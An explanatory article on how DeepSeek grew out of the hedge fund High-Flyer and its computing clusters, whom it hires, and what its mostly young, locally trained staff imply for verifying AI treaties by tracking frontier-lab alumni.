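# DeepSeek's recruitment of young Chinese graduates and what it implies for tracking AI experts

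## What is DeepSeek, and why does its staff's background matter?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 as a side project of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to The Straits Times' *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Its offices are now mainly in Beijing and Hangzhou, according to a person close to the company cited in *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). DeepSeek first took outside investment in mid-2026, raising US$7.4 billion at a valuation above US$50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026). The company does not disclose how many people it employs, but press reports cited in Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar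 el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación* (2026) put the number below 200 in 2025.

DeepSeek's main models are DeepSeek LLM (released in November 2023, with a paper in January 2024), V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V3.1 (August 2025), V3.2 (December 2025), V4 (preview in April 2026, full release that summer) and V4.1-Flash (September 2026). The newest model in the release log beside the V3.2 announcement (DeepSeek, 2025) is an update of V4.1-Flash from 17 October 2026. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

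DeepSeek became famous for R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed at about the level of the leading American chatbots. DeepSeek claimed to have built it for a fraction of the cost, and US technology shares fell.

People then started asking who had built it. Liang had already answered in a July 2024 Chinese interview, translated into English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said his staff were mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. He also said the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned to China from overseas.

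Much of the discussion that followed was about universities and immigration policy, but the claim also matters for arms control. If a state secretly broke a treaty limiting AI development, one way to detect it would be to track where the experts had gone. That only works if building a strong model requires experts of a recognisable kind, and at first sight DeepSeek seems to have built one without them.

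### What training a model takes, and where the people come in

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. A later stage, post-training, makes this text predictor useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers.

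V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (DeepSeek, 2026). A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the main training run would have taken about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, or roughly 10²⁵. That requires thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

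An AI developer needs data, chips, software and experiments. Money buys much of the raw text and, if export rules allow, the chips. The rest takes skilled people. They decide which text to keep and in what proportions, write the software that splits a single calculation across thousands of chips, some of which will fail during training, and work out why a training run has gone wrong weeks after it started.

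Judgement probably counts most in the experiments. No company can afford to try every idea at full size, so researchers test ideas on small models and guess which will still work on a large one. One example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones, and it uses a lot of memory. The new design cut that memory to between 5 and 13 per cent of what the usual design needs, according to ChinaTalk. Liang said the idea came from one young researcher who had been summarising how attention mechanisms had evolved. The company then formed a team around the idea, which took months to make work.

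Liang also gave a rough estimate of how much computing power this sort of skill can save. In 2024 he said that China's best developers were behind the best international level by a factor of two in model structure and training methods, and perhaps by another factor of two in how much a model learned from its data. Together, these gaps meant they needed four times the computing power for the same result. At the scale of V4-Pro, that is the difference between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is one founder's estimate and is now old, but it shows why chips alone do not determine what a developer can build.

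Some of this skill is in published papers. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to write down and which people acquire by doing the work or by working beside someone who can already do it. In *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, the journalist 李 (2026) reports that Yang Zhilin, who founded the rival Chinese company Moonshot AI, has described learning at Google to stop polishing results on existing measures and judge early which techniques deserve years of investment. This is a fair example of a person carrying know-how from one country to another.

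The same article describes a case that points the other way. Moonshot's researchers found early on that long chains of written reasoning improved their model, but they shelved the work because it was slow and expensive. They made it a priority again after OpenAI released o1, its reasoning model, in September 2024. Knowing that the product existed was enough to prompt the change, without anyone having to leave OpenAI.

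### Frontier labs and their alumni

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Strictly, the term covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More broadly, it also includes the AI research arms of Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The choice of definition matters for China because Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. Under the broader definition, a researcher there can have worked for a frontier lab without ever living abroad.

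*Frontier-lab alumni* are people who once worked at a frontier lab and now work elsewhere. Interns are counted separately because three months on a student project is very different exposure from four years on a core training team. A model is *near-frontier* if it is months rather than years behind the best model of the day on a stated measure. The term means little without the measure, because a model can match the best at mathematics and be a year behind at something else.

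*Alumni-based tracking* means looking for undeclared AI projects by following where frontier-lab alumni go. It is one part of people-based verification, which also includes interviews, whistleblowers and declarations of staff.

Data centres are large and use conspicuous amounts of electricity, but one reason for anyone verifying a treaty to track people too is that states may be able to hide chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed V4 with thousands of chips that intermediaries had dismantled in third countries and smuggled into China. Nvidia, which made the chips, replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched (The Straits Times carries both the report and the reply). If a state can hide its hardware, a verifier will want other evidence, and experts leave plenty. They publish, keep professional profiles, and have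 former colleagues who notice when they go quiet.

A famous precedent dates from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant a bomb project. Flyorov was watching a whole field, whereas alumni-based tracking covers only people who have worked for a handful of companies, so it takes less work but is easier to evade.

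### The argument from DeepSeek

The case against such tracking has four premises:

1. DeepSeek reached near-frontier capability.
2. It did so with almost no frontier-lab alumni.
3. Others could do the same.
4. Alumni-based tracking finds a project only through the alumni who work on it.

Therefore alumni-based tracking would miss projects that matter.

"Projects that matter" needs a careful definition. A treaty has to set a limit somewhere, and the argument is convincing only if a project a few months behind the leaders could still exceed that limit.

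So far, much of the evidence on whether DeepSeek has reached near-frontier capability comes from DeepSeek itself. The company estimated that V4 was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models (quoted in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*). Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rates the model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in programming competitions but behind closed models on coding-agent tasks, in which a model completes a many-step programming job by itself. Better evidence would come from outsiders who test DeepSeek's model and the best rival on the same day, with questions that neither developer has seen. Outside results can differ from a developer's own. DeepSeek (2026) published results for V4.1-Flash that put it ahead of flagship models, but the early outside evidence that Franzen (2026) describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts ...* pointed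 to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

It is also unclear in what sense DeepSeek "reached" the frontier. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused the company of distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of theirs. If distillation supplied much of the capability, DeepSeek got near the frontier partly by relying on companies already there, and a project without access to their models could not do the same. Account records and tests of how much such data improves a model would help settle this.

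Testing the premise about alumni requires each person's career history, with internships counted separately. Liang's statement is limited evidence because it covers one model, comes from a founder describing his own company, and concerns people who came back from overseas. Someone who had spent three years at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be local in Liang's sense but still a frontier-lab alumnus in the wider sense. Treating US experience as a proxy could overcount alumni. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) found that about a quarter of the 223 DeepSeek authors it studied had some experience in the United States, but that group can include someone who earned a doctorate in Illinois and never worked at a lab such as OpenAI.

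It also matters when staff joined. AsiaOne reported that DeepSeek announced in June 2026 that it would at least double the size of every department, and the backgrounds of people who joined after that don't show who built V2 or R1. Ideally, the evidence would also show who did the decisive work, since one experienced person in the right role might contribute more than fifty graduates.

The premise that others could do the same is the hardest to test, because it concerns projects that may not exist yet. One approach is to count how many other developers got close to the frontier without alumni. Another is to list what DeepSeek had that an imitator might lack. According to ChinaTalk, High-Flyer's backing made DeepSeek the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek could also study other people's papers and open models, which might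 no longer be published under a strict treaty. It recruits openly on social media, which a secret project could hardly do. But DeepSeek has since published its own methods and weights, so the next team of graduates would start well ahead of where Liang's team started in 2023.

The premise about how tracking works is close to true by definition. It is still unclear whether anyone proposes to use alumni-based tracking on its own, and how many alumni it takes to reveal a project. The texts of the proposals can answer the first question. On the second, an inspector may need only one name to start asking questions, so finding almost no alumni is very different from finding none. A few forgotten interns could matter a lot, but only if the inspector's list includes interns.

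Researchers could even run the test on past data. They would take everyone who had left a frontier lab by mid-2023, follow them for a year, and see whether any of them led to DeepSeek before it released V2 in May 2024.

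## How did a hedge fund come to build language models?

A quantitative fund uses mathematical models to make its trading decisions. Its researchers collect market data, such as the price and size of every trade, and look for patterns that predict which shares will rise. They then backtest each pattern by calculating what it would have earned in past years. If the results are good, software trades on the pattern with clients' money and the fund charges a fee. High-Flyer reports that it has collected such data since 2008 and holds more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of it from thousands of sources.

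Part of this work is close to training a language model. Both involve fitting a model to a very large body of data, and both need storage that feeds data to the chips quickly and software that keeps the chips busy. Both also require strict testing. Someone who tries 1,000 worthless trading rules should expect about 50 to pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, so careful funds hold back some data to retest the rules that pass. AI researchers have the same problem when they run hundreds of small experiments and pick the best-looking result.

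Other parts of building a language model are new to a fund. Its staff don't learn from trading shares which web pages to train on, how to design an attention mechanism, or how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. A fund can also tell fairly quickly from its profits and losses whether its predictions were right, but there is no equally good measure of a chatbot's answers. High-Flyer did build some language software to analyse financial behaviour, but its purpose was much narrower than a general chatbot's.

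Trading also needs far less computing power. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist 于 (2023) asked Liang whether he had built his computing cluster to predict prices. Liang replied that for purely quantitative investing "just a few cards would be enough". (A card is a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models.) So the fund's ordinary business doesn't explain why it had thousands of GPUs.

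### From student trading to 10,000 chips

Liang, born in 1985, is a schoolteacher's son from Zhanjiang, a poor city in Guangdong province. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University, stayed for a master's degree in information and communication engineering, and wrote his thesis on tracking objects with a cheap camera. He and two classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. After university he rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried several fields before settling on finance. The Asia Business Daily reports that he and Xu Jin, another Zhejiang graduate, founded an investment firm called Jacobi in 2013. High-Flyer followed in 2015.

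High-Flyer began with simple models of price and volume. It first took a share position using a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) on 21 October 2016, according to its own timeline, and by the end of 2017 nearly all its strategies used AI. Bloomberg reports that the fund brought AI into its products in 2018. By 2021 the firm managed more than 90 billion yuan.

Nearly all of China's top quantitative funds had at least one founder who had worked at an American or European hedge fund. 于 describes High-Flyer as the only exception. Liang had therefore already seen a local team without that experience reach the top of its industry, which probably made him more willing to try the same thing with language models.

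Around 2018, High-Flyer's models outgrew single machines. In 2019 the firm registered an AI company and began building clusters, large groups of chips that work together on one task.

| Cluster | Year | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer I, first stage | 2019 | 500 GPUs | not stated |
| Fire-Flyer I, complete | 2020 | 1,100 GPUs | about 200 million yuan |
| Fire-Flyer II | from 2021 | about 10,000 Nvidia A100s | 1 billion yuan |

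Accounts differ on whether the complete Fire-Flyer I dates from 2019 or 2020. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months.

High-Flyer was probably running about 5,000 A100 chips at the start of 2022 and 10,000 by the end, although it is usually said to have had all 10,000 in 2021, well before the United States restricted exports of the chip in autumn 2022. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's paper on the cluster, describes two zones of about 600 servers each, with eight chips to a server. According to High-Flyer's timeline, the cluster doubled its capacity after a first phase and logged 56.74 million GPU-hours in the year of the doubling, evidently 2022. About 6,500 chips running day and night for a year would produce that total. High-Flyer may still have bought all the chips in 2021 and installed half of them later.

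Liang said he bought the chips out of curiosity. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. One of his business partners described him to the Financial Times as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" whose plan for 10,000 chips nobody took seriously (quoted in Fortune, 2025). High-Flyer had computing power to spare, and in the year of the doubling it gave 27 per cent of its GPU-hours, which would otherwise have been idle, to supporting research.

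It's less clear that Liang was already planning for large language models. He told 于 that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made the need for computing power obvious in 2020. Yet An and colleagues explain that they designed Fire-Flyer II mainly for other kinds of deep learning, at a time when popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. They left room for faster links between the chips and added them once language models arrived.

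### How the cluster worked

Nvidia sold the A100 in its own DGX server, which joined eight chips with fast direct links, and as a cheaper plug-in card. High-Flyer chose the card. An and colleagues found that their servers did basic matrix calculations at about 83 per cent of the speed of a DGX for 60 per cent of the price. They calculate that a DGX cluster of the same size would have needed 1,320 network switches, while theirs used 122 and cost about half as much overall. Its GPU servers drew about 3 megawatts (1,250 servers at 2.5 kilowatts each), no more than a mid-sized factory, so such clusters may be hard to find by their electricity use.

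The drawback was communication between chips. When many chips train one model, each chip works on different examples and calculates its own gradient, a list of small changes to make to the parameters. Before the next step, the chips have to add up all their gradients and share the total, an operation called allreduce. If allreduce is slow, expensive chips sit idle.

On High-Flyer's servers, Nvidia's standard software for allreduce managed only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second. The engineers consulted AMD and Nvidia and traced the problem to a feature missing from the servers' AMD processors. They wrote a replacement called HFReduce, which works in four steps:

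1. It copies the gradients from the eight cards into the server's main memory.
2. The ordinary processor adds them up.
3. The servers exchange their sums and combine them.
4. Each server copies the grand total back to its cards.

HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second while leaving the GPUs free to keep calculating, and it halved the training time of one standard image-recognition model.

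The team wrote much of the other software too. Their storage system, 3FS, could read data at 8 terabytes per second. A scheduler let researchers share the cluster by interrupting jobs and resuming them later. Another program saved the state of a training run every five minutes, so the team lost only a few minutes of work when a chip broke. A weekly check took faulty servers out of service. When the team trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 640 chips instead of 40, each step ran about 12 times as fast, compared with 16 times under perfect scaling.

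HFReduce and 3FS predate DeepSeek's founding. High-Flyer's *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI* lists both as part of Fire-Flyer II, with usage statistics for February 2022, when 96 per cent of the cluster was in use. An and colleagues were writing in 2024, so some of the other work they describe could date from after the founding. The software for splitting very large models across chips probably does, because High-Flyer had little need for it before.

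DeepSeek presents its later work as a continuation of this. *Insights into DeepSeek V3* (2025), its paper on the hardware behind V3, credits the model's low training cost to designing software and hardware together, and cites Fire-Flyer as the earlier demonstration of that approach. V3 was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a different chip from Fire-Flyer's, so mostly software and experience carried over.

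### Who moved from the fund to DeepSeek?

Liang started hiring for language models at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. High-Flyer announced the project in April 2023 and named it DeepSeek in May. A profile in Fortune (2025) links the move to regulatory pressure on quantitative trading. High-Flyer had also apologised to investors in December 2021 for record losses at some of its funds. Those losses may have made a second line of work more attractive, but they can't explain the computing power, because High-Flyer had begun building Fire-Flyer II before they occurred.

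Little has been published about who moved from High-Flyer to DeepSeek. In May 2023 Liang said that an initial team was in place but short of staff, so High-Flyer would second some people to it. He didn't say how many or in what roles, and no published count seems to exist. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes DeepSeek as having started as Fire-Flyer, a deep-learning research branch of the fund. If that's right, much of the first team may already have been working together. High-Flyer's investment and research team had about 160 members in 2021, so the group that moved can't have been very large.

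The Fire-Flyer paper lists 52 authors, including Liang, all affiliated with DeepSeek. Some may have joined in 2023 or 2024 and worked only on the later parts, so they may not all have helped build the cluster at High-Flyer. Matching the names against High-Flyer's older software releases and the authors' career profiles would better identify who did. The best guess is that most of those who moved to DeepSeek were engineers who ran the cluster and wrote its software, since DeepSeek needed those skills immediately and traders had less to offer.

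Liang is the one undisputed transfer from the hedge fund to DeepSeek. In a 2024 article that ChinaTalk translated, industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers described him as strong in both infrastructure and modelling, a combination they considered very rare in China. Zihan Wang, a doctoral student who interned at DeepSeek for six months in 2024, told Bloomberg that Liang ran many experiments on his own.

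### What the fund's money allowed

Building language models was already expensive in 2023. 于 put the cost of starting at 50 million yuan and the cost of a single training run at about 10 million. Liang talked to venture capital firms, but they wanted products soon and a way to sell their shares later, while he wanted to do research. High-Flyer paid from its research budget instead. It could afford to do so even after its bad years, because it still managed about 60 billion yuan in 2024, and every percentage point of annual fees on that sum would bring in 600 million yuan.

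This gave DeepSeek unusual freedom. In mid-2024 it was the only one of China's seven main language-model start-ups with no consumer product, and it had raised no outside capital. It sold developers access to its models, at what Liang called a small profit. Its free chatbot came only in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. A company with impatient investors would have found it harder to let a team spend months on a new attention mechanism that might not work. Liang said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been.

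By 2026 money mattered more. The Information reported in April that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital at a valuation of more than US$10 billion. In June the valuation was about five times that. The round totaled roughly 50 billion yuan. According to Perfil, about 30 billion came from outsiders, including the technology company Tencent and a state-backed AI fund, and about 20 billion came from Liang.

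The terms kept Liang in charge. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, had no voting rights and could not exit for five years. Reuters was relaying a report by The Information that it could not verify, but Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* also reports the partnership and the five-year lock-in, citing people familiar with the deal. The state-backed fund was an exception, investing about US$150 million directly in the company. Liang owned nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek before the round. Some of the new investors have pressed him to find more ways to charge users.

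Liang's own contribution was worth about US$3 billion. In January 2025 Bloomberg had estimated his stake in High-Flyer at US$71 million. That stake may not have been his whole fortune, but a gap that large suggests outsiders had little idea how much money DeepSeek could draw on. A start-up that raises capital has to tell investors about its staff and plans. DeepSeek could avoid doing so for its first three years, as could a secret project with a rich sponsor.

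### Did DeepSeek start from nothing?

Counting from May 2023, DeepSeek took about six months to release its first language model and a year to release V2. Counting from the first Fire-Flyer cluster in 2019, it took about four years to release the first model and five to release V2. The longer count better reflects what the organisation had learned, but perhaps not what individual graduates had learned, since many of them arrived late in that period.

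By the time they began building language models, High-Flyer's engineers had already solved many of the problems of slow networks, overloaded storage and failing hardware. A new team with the same chips would have had to solve them while also learning to build the models. One can still argue that the cluster years didn't matter much, since High-Flyer's early models were small, its cheap cards reached their limits with the first generation of language models, and knowing how to run 10,000 chips is different from knowing what to train on them. But the engineers had acquired a good deal of tacit knowledge, and nothing in the fund's history suggests that they got it from a frontier lab. An imitator would need people like them and a sponsor prepared to wait, as well as the chips.

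None of this helps much with tracking AI experts through their former employers, however. An inspector with a list of former OpenAI or Google researchers would have had no obvious reason to look at a hedge fund in Hangzhou, but would have found High-Flyer quickly by checking large chip buyers, since the company advertised Fire-Flyer II on its own website.

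## Whom does DeepSeek hire?

Liang staffed DeepSeek mainly with young people who had little work experience. He explained why in two interviews with Waves, a publication of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr, published in May 2023 and July 2024. Much of the later press coverage of the company's young staff draws on these interviews.

### Liang's case against experience

In 2023 Liang said that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people who have done the job before, but he thought basic skills, creativity and passion matter more in the long term. *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes his reasoning that an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to explore and think hard, and so finds a solution that suits the present situation.

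Multi-head latent attention supports his argument. An AI researcher told Waves that hardly anyone had succeeded in changing the attention mechanism since its invention, and that most organisations would have dropped such an idea early for lack of confidence. A newcomer is more likely to try it anyway. The argument is weaker for engineering, where someone who has seen a storage system fail under load will usually fix the next one faster than a clever graduate. DeepSeek probably had such engineers from High-Flyer, so it could hire beginners for other work.

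Liang may also have hired young graduates because China had few top experts to recruit. He conceded in 2024 that the top 50 experts in the field might not be in China, and said that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

Translations of his description of the staff in that interview (fresh graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, people a few years out of university) differ slightly. ChinaTalk calls the doctoral students "PhD candidates", but KrASIA's English version of a 36Kr report calls them "doctoral interns". If KrASIA is right, they were still enrolled at a university while they worked at DeepSeek, and could appear as authors on its papers without ever having been employees.

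Liang's remark that there were no returnees applied only to the V2 team. He also had a reason to make it, since he spent much of the interview arguing that Chinese companies could do original work instead of following American ones. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) found 80 researchers with some US affiliation among DeepSeek's wider group of contributors.

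### Which graduates, and how they arrive

DeepSeek recruits from China's top universities. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) names Tsinghua and Peking, Beijing's two most prestigious universities, and describes a team of current students and recent graduates. Marina Zhang, who works on China at the University of Technology Sydney, told the magazine that the core technical staff came almost entirely from Chinese universities. She said many had worked on national AI projects at places such as Tsinghua's AIR lab and Peking's Wang Xuan Institute.

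"Inexperienced" here means without a long career in industry. A fifth-year doctoral student has spent years reading the literature, running experiments and writing papers, which is much of what a junior researcher at a company does, though with fewer chips. Such a student usually lacks practice with very large training runs.

The only published figure for age is consistent with this. Global Times' *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025), an opinion piece in a state-run newspaper, put the average age of the research and development staff at about 28. Someone who starts university at 18 and spends four years on a first degree and five on a doctorate finishes at 27. An average of 28 therefore suggests that the staff have new doctorates, or shorter degrees and a few years of work experience. However, the newspaper was celebrating DeepSeek as a national success,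 and a few much older people could hold important positions without raising the average much.

Internships probably double as a trial period. A student can work at DeepSeek for some months before either side commits, and the company sees how the student handles real problems, which an interview shows poorly. This route is hard to follow for anyone tracking experts, because it begins inside a university, before the recruit has had any employer to list.

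DeepSeek reportedly also limited how much work experience its hires could have. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Chinese news magazine, describes an unwritten rule that the company rejected anyone with more than eight years' experience and took people with more than five only if they were outstanding. ChainCatcher's *Uncovering DeepSeek* quotes a headhunter who had worked with the company and said the usual maximum was three to five years, and that it rejected anyone with more than eight. The rule is hard to check because it is unwritten, and the two accounts are so similar that they may come from the same headhunter. Xinmin Weekly also reports that Liang did not poach engineers from large Chinese companies or foreign technology firms.

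In *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, Jiang describes the preference a little differently, as one for new graduates or people early in their AI careers. The second group would include a 35-year-old who had just moved into AI.

### Pay, and people from outside computing

Pay was part of DeepSeek's appeal. Fortune reported that its pay was on par with that of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents' New Career Choice* (Sun, 2025) cites a 36Kr report that DeepSeek paid more than ByteDance. A commentator in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* said the company was willing to outbid ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for exceptional young people.

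None of them gives a salary. As a rough guide to the market, a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore had offers of 2 to 3 million yuan a year (about US$300,000 to US$440,000) for technical management jobs at leading Chinese technology companies, according to *归国者*, a June 2026 article in The Business Times on returning researchers. Liang said his staff often put doing research before making money. That may well be true, but they did not have to choose between the two at DeepSeek.

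DeepSeek has also hired people who did not train as programmers. Burleigh reports that Liang brought humanities graduates into the engineering teams to help refine the models. She supports this with his remark that everyone has "their own unique journey". The remark is weak evidence, because in the 2024 interview he was explaining how staff divide up the work.

The practice still makes sense, because somebody has to decide during post-training what a good answer looks like, and a programmer may be a poor judge of an essay or a business presentation. The company's later job notices are better evidence. In late 2026 DeepSeek was looking for people to improve AI agents, models that carry out whole tasks by themselves, for office work. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026), it wanted candidates who had produced professional or creative work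 and cared about clear presentation and design. Their job would include finding the agents' weaknesses, devising tests and preparing training data.

### How newcomers get to work

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek generally did not define roles in advance. People arrived with their own ideas, discussed problems with whoever was interested, and divided the work among themselves. He said the company had no hierarchies or separate departments, and that anyone with an idea could use chips on the training cluster at any time without approval.

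The freedom had a limit. Once an idea showed promise, management allocated people and chips from above. Multi-head latent attention went through both stages.

A company with 10,000 chips can let graduates experiment like this because a small test uses little of its computing capacity. Suppose a researcher tests an idea on a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The test takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about one eighty-thousandth of V4-Pro's main training run. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format normally used for training. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed, 64 of them finish the test in a little over four hours. High-Flyer's 10,000-chip cluster could run about 150 such tests at once if it had no other work.

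A graduate can therefore have an idea in the morning, see it fail by the evening and try something else the next day. A doctoral student with eight chips would wait about a day and a half for the same result. After a year, the graduate has had much more practice and so has much more tacit knowledge. Liang seems to agree. When Waves asked what would protect DeepSeek from competitors once it had published its methods, he pointed to colleagues who grow and accumulate know-how through the work. A competitor that copied DeepSeek's hiring but lacked its spare computing power would probably get much less out of the same graduates.

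The beginners also had a boss who understood their work. According to Waves, Liang read papers, wrote code and joined group discussions every day, and people in the industry told its interviewers that he knew the details better than front-line researchers. Under a less technical manager, the graduates might have wasted a lot of computing power on bad ideas.

It's less certain how much of this has survived the company's growth. In 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors circulated in China. In the version on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, Liang says that DeepSeek still has no formal organisation or performance targets, and that an unwritten shared vision holds it together. He admits that this has drawbacks. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. It agrees with the 2024 interview, but this only mildly supports its authenticity, since a forger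 could have read that interview.

### Why they stayed in China

*DeepSeek's rise shows why China's top AI talent is skipping Silicon Valley*, by the journalist Viola Zhou for Rest of World, gives visa hurdles and high living costs abroad as reasons why more Chinese AI researchers were choosing jobs at home. Sun, who draws on the report, adds the wish to live near family and the chance to take on an important role early. Graduates also had better employers to choose from in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and start-ups such as StepFun and MiniMax.

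Sun retells the case of Zizheng Pan, who finished an internship at Nvidia in 2023. He could have stayed in Silicon Valley but joined DeepSeek, then a new and little-known company. When DeepSeek became famous, his former mentor at Nvidia, Zhiding Yu, wrote that many of the company's best people came from China and did not need an American employer to succeed. Pan had worked at a frontier lab in the wider sense, though only as an intern, and he came to DeepSeek from abroad. His case doesn't necessarily contradict Liang, who was speaking only of V2, but it doesn't fit "all local" as a description of the whole company.

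Liang's own explanation was that the best people want to work on the hardest problems. He thought China underrated its top researchers because so few companies there attempted fundamental work, so the researchers had no chance to show what they could do. If he was right, DeepSeek could choose from strong researchers whom its competitors had overlooked. A company that tried to hire such people in 2026 would face more competition, partly because DeepSeek had shown how capable they were.

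There is fairly little evidence about the researchers' motives. Zhou told the Columbia Journalism Review that people in Chinese technology companies are reluctant to talk to foreign media, and that most reporters, including her, have to work from abroad by telephone and by following people online. After the R1 release, she read DeepSeek researchers' posts on X and found them proud of a scientific result and eager to discuss it with American colleagues. This is useful evidence against the idea that they saw themselves mainly as competing with the United States. But people will naturally sound pleased with their choice of employer just after a major success, and the posts don't show what they were thinking when they took the job.

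Across the AI field, more Chinese researchers who studied abroad appear to be returning, though most still stay away. The Economist looked at researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 per cent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Business Times. Many of DeepSeek's recruits had studied in China, so they only had to decide not to leave.

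State pressure may also play a part by now. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Business Times, reported that Chinese authorities have advised leading AI experts since early 2025 against travelling to the United States, citing national security and the risk of leaks. The advice came too late to explain who built V2 or R1, but it could help DeepSeek keep people.

### Experienced engineers arrive in 2026

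If DeepSeek ever applied the eight-year cut-off to everyone, it had stopped by March 2026. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek that month hired Cui Tianyi, who had spent nearly nine years at the American trading firm Jane Street in Hong Kong and four at a trading company he co-founded. Cui now heads the team that builds DeepSeek's harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent by, for instance, letting it use tools and keeping track of what it has done.

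Cui had about 13 years of work experience, but it was in finance. Like Liang, he came to language models from quantitative trading, so tracking former staff of frontier labs would not have identified him.

DeepSeek's notice about doubling every department followed on 25 June. The title of Hale (2026), *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, comes from the company's appeal to applicants. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The notice listed 33 kinds of job, from deep-learning research and data strategy to operations and corporate functions. Some were for building a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). The mention of departments seems to conflict with Liang's claim in 2024 that there were none, although the word may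 just have meant teams.

In early September Cui advertised about 150 more jobs on X. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* reports that DeepSeek wanted engineers with two to ten years' experience. Some would work on servers, data and the systems that researchers use. Others would build "elastic computing" for agents, software that starts and stops large numbers of computing environments as agents need them. Cui explained that data, training jobs, users and requests were growing fast, and that the existing systems might not handle the load. Global Times noted that none of the jobs was in AI research.

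These numbers are large for DeepSeek, whose total staff had passed 300 by the release of V4, according to Chinese media cited by Global Times. If the company started from 300 and filled all 150 posts, a third of its staff would be newly hired engineers, most of them probably with several years in industry.

This probably reflects a change in DeepSeek's needs rather than in Liang's view of experience. DeepSeek had 129 million monthly users in June 2026, according to a market researcher quoted by Yicai Global. Keeping a service of that size running is the kind of work for which Liang had accepted in 2023 that ready experience is useful. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that DeepSeek was turning from a small research organisation into a large service provider. The September notice does not show that it had begun to prefer older researchers.

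Later reports fit this reading. In October people familiar with the company described rapid expansion, and on 1 December TechNode reported openings for interns and full-time staff in the new agent teams. Candidates needed extensive experience with popular agent products, an understanding of model training and skill in coding with AI. A student could meet all these requirements, since agent products were still new and anyone could practise with them at home.

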